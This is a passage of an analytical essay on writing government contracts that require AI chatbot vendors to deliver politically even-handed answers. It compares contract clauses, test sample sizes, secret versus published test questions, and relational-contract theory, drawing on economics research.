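2. Test threshold: "In each quarterly test, the model will treat mirrored requests equally in at least 95% of 400 pairs. The evaluator in Schedule A will grade the answers."
3. Effort standard: "The vendor will use reasonable efforts to make the model's answers on contested policy even-handed."
4. Disclosure: "The vendor will give the agency its model specification for contested policy, will train and configure the model to follow it, and will give 30 days' notice of any change."
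5. Exit: "The agency may end this contract on 30 days' notice without giving a reason. It will pay only for past service, and the vendor will help it move to another product at no charge."

| Clause | What the agency must prove | How a vendor could comply in letter only | Who has the most discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome warranty | That the answers were not even-handed | Adopt the cheapest reasonable reading, such as declining political questions | A judge, if the parties disagree |
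| Test threshold | A score below 95% | Train on the tested topics and neglect the rest | Whoever writes the questions and grades the answers |
| Effort standard | That the vendor did less than it reasonably could | Hold reviews and file reports without changing the model | The vendor, until a judge reviews its conduct |
| Disclosure | That the vendor withheld the document or didn't follow it | Write a specification that permits almost anything | The vendor |
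| Exit | Only that it gave notice | Make leaving slow and expensive | The agency |

Suppose the employee complains again that a summary has nine sentences against work requirements and four in favor. Under the outcome warranty, the agency and the vendor would again argue about what a fair summary would have been. Under the threshold clause, the complaint matters only if the quarterly test includes similar questions. Under the effort standard, the agency would check the vendor's records to see whether it had made the required effort.

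The disclosure clause could settle the complaint, depending on what the vendor wrote. If its specification requires the model to give each side similar space in a summary, the agency can point to the nine and the four. If it says "be balanced where appropriate", the agency gains very little. But the agency can read the document before it signs and compare it with what other bidders offer, so vendors have some reason to write a specific one. A court can easily check whether a vendor handed over a document, but it is harder to prove whether the model follows it, since even leading models often disagree about whether an answer complies with a specification.

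The exit clause doesn't require anyone to define fairness, but its value depends on the agency's alternatives. Suppose a rival's more balanced model would be worth $1 million a year more to the agency, two years remain on the contract, and moving would cost $3 million in new connections and staff training. The agency will stay, because it would gain only $2 million by moving. The current vendor can even let its service get worse, since the agency gains by leaving only if the gap exceeds $1.5 million a year. If the vendor has to pay half the cost of the move, that threshold falls to $750,000. The promise of free help with the move may therefore matter more than the right to leave.

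Some governments give up the option of leaving a contract for many years. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) analyzes AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah, some of which last a decade or more. Only 2.4% of their provisions address fairness and accountability, and 77% are boilerplate. An agency can make leaving easier by storing its prompts, records and test questions in a form that other products can use, and by running a second model for part of the work.

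### How large a test has to be

Among the five clauses, only the test threshold turns even-handedness into a number. A model passes if it treats at least 380 of the 400 pairs equally, so it can fail up to 20. If it treats each pair equally with probability *p*, and the pairs are independent, its chance of passing is

Σ C(400, k) (1 − p)ᵏ p⁴⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 0 to 20.

The same formula, with up to 200 failures, works for a test of 4,000 pairs.

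| True rate of equal treatment | Chance of passing with 400 pairs | Chance of passing with 4,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 93% | 7% | Almost 0% |
| 95% | 56% | 52% |
| 97% | 99% | Almost 100% |

A model that exactly meets the 95% standard fails the smaller test 44% of the time, while a model at 93% passes it about one time in fifteen. A cautious vendor will therefore want a model at 97% before it signs, and will charge for the extra work. A less cautious vendor can bid with a model at 93% and hope it passes by chance.

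A larger sample separates the 93% model from the 97% model almost perfectly, but a model exactly at 95% would still fail a 95% pass mark about half the time. Setting the pass mark a little below the promised rate solves this. With 4,000 pairs and a pass mark of 94%, a 95% model fails less than 1% of the time and a 93% model passes less than 1% of the time. With only 400 pairs and the same mark, the 95% model would fail 15% of the time and the 93% model would pass 25% of the time.

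These figures hold only for a single attempt. A vendor who can take the 400-pair test ten times with new questions and submit the best result has about an even chance of passing with a 93% model. The contract should therefore fix the date and count every attempt. The figures also depend on the pairs being independent. If the 400 pairs cover only 40 topics and the model tends to pass or fail a whole topic, the test is closer to one with 40 pairs.

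Increasing the sample size doesn't fix a test that leaves out topics. Suppose 20% of employees' political questions are about subjects the test doesn't cover, and the model treats the two sides equally 95% of the time on covered subjects but only 70% of the time on the others. Its real rate is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%, but a test of 4,000 pairs will give a result very close to 95%, and a test of 40,000 will only narrow the margin of error around that figure. The agency would learn more from 400 pairs covering the subjects its employees ask about.

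### Published tests, secret tests and random draws

If the agency publishes the test questions, the vendor knows what it has to do and outsiders can repeat the test. But the vendor can also train its model on the questions. This may happen unintentionally, because developers collect training text from the web, which may include the questions. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of multilingual skills, keeps its questions private and releases only sample items, on the grounds that developers can sometimes detect such contamination but can't undo it. Contamination can inflate scores substantially. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), some models were up to 13% less accurate on a private copy of a well-known mathematics test than on the public one.

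*Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2004) compares announcing test questions to telling drivers which miles of road the police will patrol. Drivers will slow down on those miles and speed on the others. But if the police have few cars and keep their locations secret, drivers may decide to speed everywhere.

The same reasoning applies to a vendor. Suppose employees ask about 100 political topics, the vendor must spend $10,000 per topic to balance the answers, and the agency can afford to test ten topics.

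| Penalty for each topic that fails | Topics the vendor fixes if the agency announces the ten | Topics the vendor fixes if the ten are a secret random choice |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 10 | 0 |
| $150,000 | 10 | 100 |

If the agency keeps its choice of topics secret, each topic has a one-in-ten chance of being tested. A $50,000 penalty then costs the vendor an average of only $5,000 per neglected topic, so neglecting all the topics costs less than fixing them. A $150,000 penalty costs an average of $15,000 per neglected topic, so the vendor fixes everything. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) finds that the best rule depends on the costs of learning and of monitoring. An agency with a small testing budget and weak penalties should announce which topics it will test.

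Secret tests also have drawbacks. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) finds that hiding which task will earn the larger reward makes gaming less attractive but puts more risk on the supplier, who will want to be paid for it. A vendor that fails a secret test can't tell whether its model or the test was slanted. Under terms like GSA's March draft, officials could use secret questions to redefine "even-handed". After an election, for example, they could replace question pairs on gun control with pairs on a subject where they know the model does badly.

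An agency can avoid the worst problems of both approaches by agreeing on a large pool of questions and drawing each test from it at random. The vendor would see the list of topics, the grading rules and some sample pairs before signing. Each side could write half the pool and strike out a limited number of the other's questions. An outside evaluator would hold the pool, draw the pairs and publish them with the model's answers after the test. If 1,000 pairs from a pool of 20,000 leaked, the vendor would know about 5% of the pairs in any draw. Even if its model handled all those pairs perfectly, the model's score would rise only from 93% to about 93.4%.

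Combining a public set of questions with a private one is already common, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). *Know2Guess* (2026) recommends refreshing the private set from recent sources, releasing it after a delay, and reporting public and private results separately. A large gap between the two results would suggest that a vendor had trained for the published questions.

Schools provide some evidence that fresh questions catch cheating. Jacob and Levitt (2002), in *Catching Cheating Teachers*, used an algorithm to choose more than 100 Chicago classrooms for a second test. Scores fell sharply in the classrooms flagged for likely cheating. Classrooms that had improved a lot without looking suspicious kept their gains.

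*LLM Olympiad* (2026) argues for a sealed exam when a claim about a model needs strong assurance, but the parties have to trust whoever runs it. If the agency alone can hire and dismiss the evaluator, the evaluator has a reason to find what officials expect. An evaluator who depends on the vendor has a reason to favor the vendor. The parties could split the fee and appoint an evaluator for several tests, so that neither can replace it after a bad result. The evaluator would still decide the close cases, on which even careful graders disagree, but it would have less at stake than either party.

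### When future business does the enforcing

Few buyers rely on the written contract alone. In a relational contract, the parties make promises that no court could enforce, and they keep them because each wants to continue doing business with the other. These promises can depend on facts that the parties can observe but a court cannot verify. For example, an agency might promise a bonus for each year in which its own reviewers find the model's answers even-handed.

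Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2001), in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm*, work out when the parties will keep such promises. In simplified form, the condition is

T ≤ (S − F)/r.

T is the most the two sides together could gain by breaking their promises once. S is what the relationship is worth to both of them each year, F is what they would get each year from the best alternative arrangement, and r is the interest rate.

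Suppose a vendor can save $3 million by neglecting neutrality, so the agency promises a $3 million bonus to prevent this. At the end of the year, the agency could keep the money by claiming that the answers were slanted. If the relationship is worth $1 million a year more than the alternative and the interest rate is 10%, ending it would cost the agency and the vendor a combined $10 million in future value. That is more than the $3 million at stake, so the promise can be credible.

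Informal promises of neutrality are harder to sustain because an agency and a vendor who honestly disagree about an answer may each think the other is cheating. An easy exit can also weaken these promises, because an agency that can replace its vendor quickly has less to lose if the relationship breaks down, though it also needs the promises less. Baker and colleagues find that even a mediocre alternative can make a better relational contract impossible.

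Frydlinger and Hart (2024), in *Overcoming contractual incompleteness*, rely more on people's sense of fairness. In their theory, a party who gets less than it feels entitled to will retaliate by "shading", or doing the job worse in ways the contract can't prevent. To narrow disagreement over what each party is entitled to, the parties write six principles into the contract: loyalty, equity, honesty, integrity, autonomy and reciprocity. They also meet regularly to apply these principles to unforeseen events.

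In their model, an unexpected event makes the supplier's work harder, and the buyer decides how much help to give. If each cares only about itself, the buyer offers nothing and the supplier feels entitled to full help. In one numerical example, if each side gives the other's interests a third of the weight, the buyer offers 20% and the supplier expects 80%. The gap is smaller, so the supplier shades less.

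In one of their cases, a group of hospital doctors on Vancouver Island had a growing workload under an older contract, but the health authority gave them no more money, and some of them stopped admitting emergency patients. In 2018, the two sides signed a contract with guiding principles. When Covid-19 cut the number of patients by 60%, they agreed on shorter hours and lower pay that kept every doctor employed. In another case, a facilities company had performed well mainly when its customer, Accenture, was measuring it. According to the people interviewed, this pattern ended after the companies adopted the principles.

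The evidence is a handful of successes at companies that changed several things at once, and Frydlinger, a lawyer, helped develop the method. For a chatbot, honesty looks like the most useful principle because it would oblige a vendor to report a slanted test result that the agency hadn't asked about. Adding "neutrality" as a seventh principle probably wouldn't work as well. Frydlinger and Hart think their principles have force because they rest on widely shared social norms, and people don't share a norm about what counts as neutral. Frydlinger and Hart also acknowledge that an opportunistic party could threaten to sue over an ambiguous principle to win a concession.

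### Rigid and flexible terms in the laboratory

Experiments support the idea that open terms cause resentment. In *Contracts as Reference Points*, Fehr, Hart and Zehnder (2011) had buyers choose between a rigid contract, which fixed the price, and a flexible one, which let the buyer pick a price from a range after both sides had learned the seller's costs. Sellers competed for each contract in an auction, which set the fixed price or the bottom of the range. Costs were low 80% of the time. When they were high, the price in a rigid contract didn't cover them, and no trade took place.

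The seller then chose normal or low quality. Low quality cost the seller 5 points more and made the product worth 40 points less to the buyer, so a selfish seller would never choose it. Under standard assumptions, flexible contracts should have been better for buyers because they allowed trade in every round.

| | Rigid contract | Flexible contract |
|---|---|---|
| Average price when costs were low | 40.7 | 51.1 |
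| Share of sellers providing normal quality when costs were low | 94% | 75% |
| Buyer's average payoff, all rounds | 77.9 | 68.9 |
| Seller's average payoff, all rounds | 18.1 | 27.2 |

Buyers with flexible contracts paid more than buyers with fixed-price contracts and got low quality more often. Sellers with a fixed price got what the auction had led them to expect, but sellers with a price range could hope for up to 140, so a price of 51 could feel unfair. When the researchers lowered the top of the range to 95, the share of sellers providing normal quality in high-cost rounds rose from 70% to 95%.

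Rigid contracts also did worse without competition. When a random device set the terms instead of an auction, the share of normal quality fell to 84%, and rigid contracts were no longer more profitable for buyers. A neutrality term that the White House imposes on every vendor is more like the random price than the auction price, so vendors may resent it even if it is precise.

How much talking helps depends on the kind of talk. In a later experiment by Fehr, Hart and Zehnder, *How Do Informal Agreements and Revision Shape Contractual Reference Points?*, buyers could announce in advance what they planned to pay under a flexible contract, but shading fell only moderately. *Let’s Talk* (Brandts, Charness and Ellman, 2012) let buyers and sellers chat freely, without competition between sellers. Buyers earned 22% more from rigid contracts than from flexible ones when nobody could talk, but 34%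 more from flexible ones when they could chat. The most successful pairs used the chat to settle what the buyer would pay in each situation. *Let’s Talk* (Brandts, Ellman and Charness, 2016) found a similar shift in control treatments that avoided selection effects.

In the experiment by Fehr and colleagues, buyers did best with a rigid contract that they could revise. They kept the fixed price when costs were low and raised it when costs were high, which allowed the trade to go ahead. When buyers lowered the price for their own benefit, sellers shaded heavily.

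For an agency, the closest equivalent is to discuss some hard cases with the vendor before signing, then use a fixed test and change it only when the political questions have changed. The comparison is loose because the experiments left the price open but fixed the meaning of quality, and both sides could see what quality the seller provided. Fehr and colleagues also point out that other numbers, such as a higher chance of high costs, would favor flexible contracts.

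### Elections and short contracts

Relational contracts depend on both parties expecting a long relationship, but an agency's political leadership may soon be replaced. Suppose the agency and the vendor in the bonus example expect an election every four years, with an even chance that the new administration will abandon their understanding. The future of the relationship is worth about $4.8 million just after an election, but only about $2.4 million just before the next one. That is less than the $3 million bonus, so the agency would gain by refusing to pay. If both parties expect this, the relationship is worth less in the earlier years too, and with these numbers the promise fails from the start. The agency would still pay a $2 million bonus just before an election, but that amount wouldn't deter a vendor that saves $3 million by neglecting neutrality.

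Short contracts do less damage if renewal is likely and depends on performance. But federal agencies generally have to open new contracts to competition, so an official can't promise a vendor the next one, and may have left the job by then. Frydlinger and Hart recommend putting principles in the formal contract partly because a "new sheriff in town" may not feel bound by an informal understanding. This works when a new manager wants roughly what the old one wanted, but it won't stop a new administration from rejecting the understanding itself, as the change from the 2024 memorandum to the 2025 order suggests.

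An agency should therefore rely on informal promises more for things every administration wants, such as prompt repairs, than for the meaning of fairness. Equal treatment of mirrored requests may be an exception, because it protects whichever party is out of power, and each party expects to be out of power eventually.

### Officials with their own politics

Critics of the federal terms worry that officials will use any discretion to push a model toward their own views. The exit clause is the most open to this objection, because an official can hint at ending the contract to get the vendor to change an accurate answer the official dislikes. A better definition of "even-handed" wouldn't prevent this, because the exit clause doesn't use the word.

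Removing officials' discretion would give it to someone else, though. Under the effort and disclosure clauses, the vendor largely decides what fairness means, and voters can't remove a vendor. A contract can instead limit when officials use their discretion and make that use visible. It could allow the agency to leave only once a year, after the evaluator publishes the test results, so that officials can't threaten to leave as soon as the model gives an answer they dislike. It could require officials to put any request to change the model's political answers in writing and publish it. It could also confine such changes to the agency's own system prompt, so that they don't affect the version the public uses.

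A mirrored test adds some protection, because an official can't use it to make the chatbot argue better for work requirements than against them. A chatbot that did so would fail the test. The official could still try to fill the test with subjects on which the chatbot errs in one direction, which is a good reason to draw the questions at random from a pool that both sides wrote.

These limits on exit give the vendor less reason to fix a slant promptly, since it knows the agency can't leave until, say, next autumn. The contract could allow earlier exit for a short list of serious failures that are easy to prove, such as a hidden instruction that favors a named politician.

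None of this restrains a government willing to punish a vendor outside the contract, and the split rulings on Anthropic suggest that a vendor can't count on the courts to protect it. Officials can also wait for the next purchase and choose a vendor that already shares their politics. If the evaluator publishes the answers from that vendor's model, other people can at least see how it treats the other political side.
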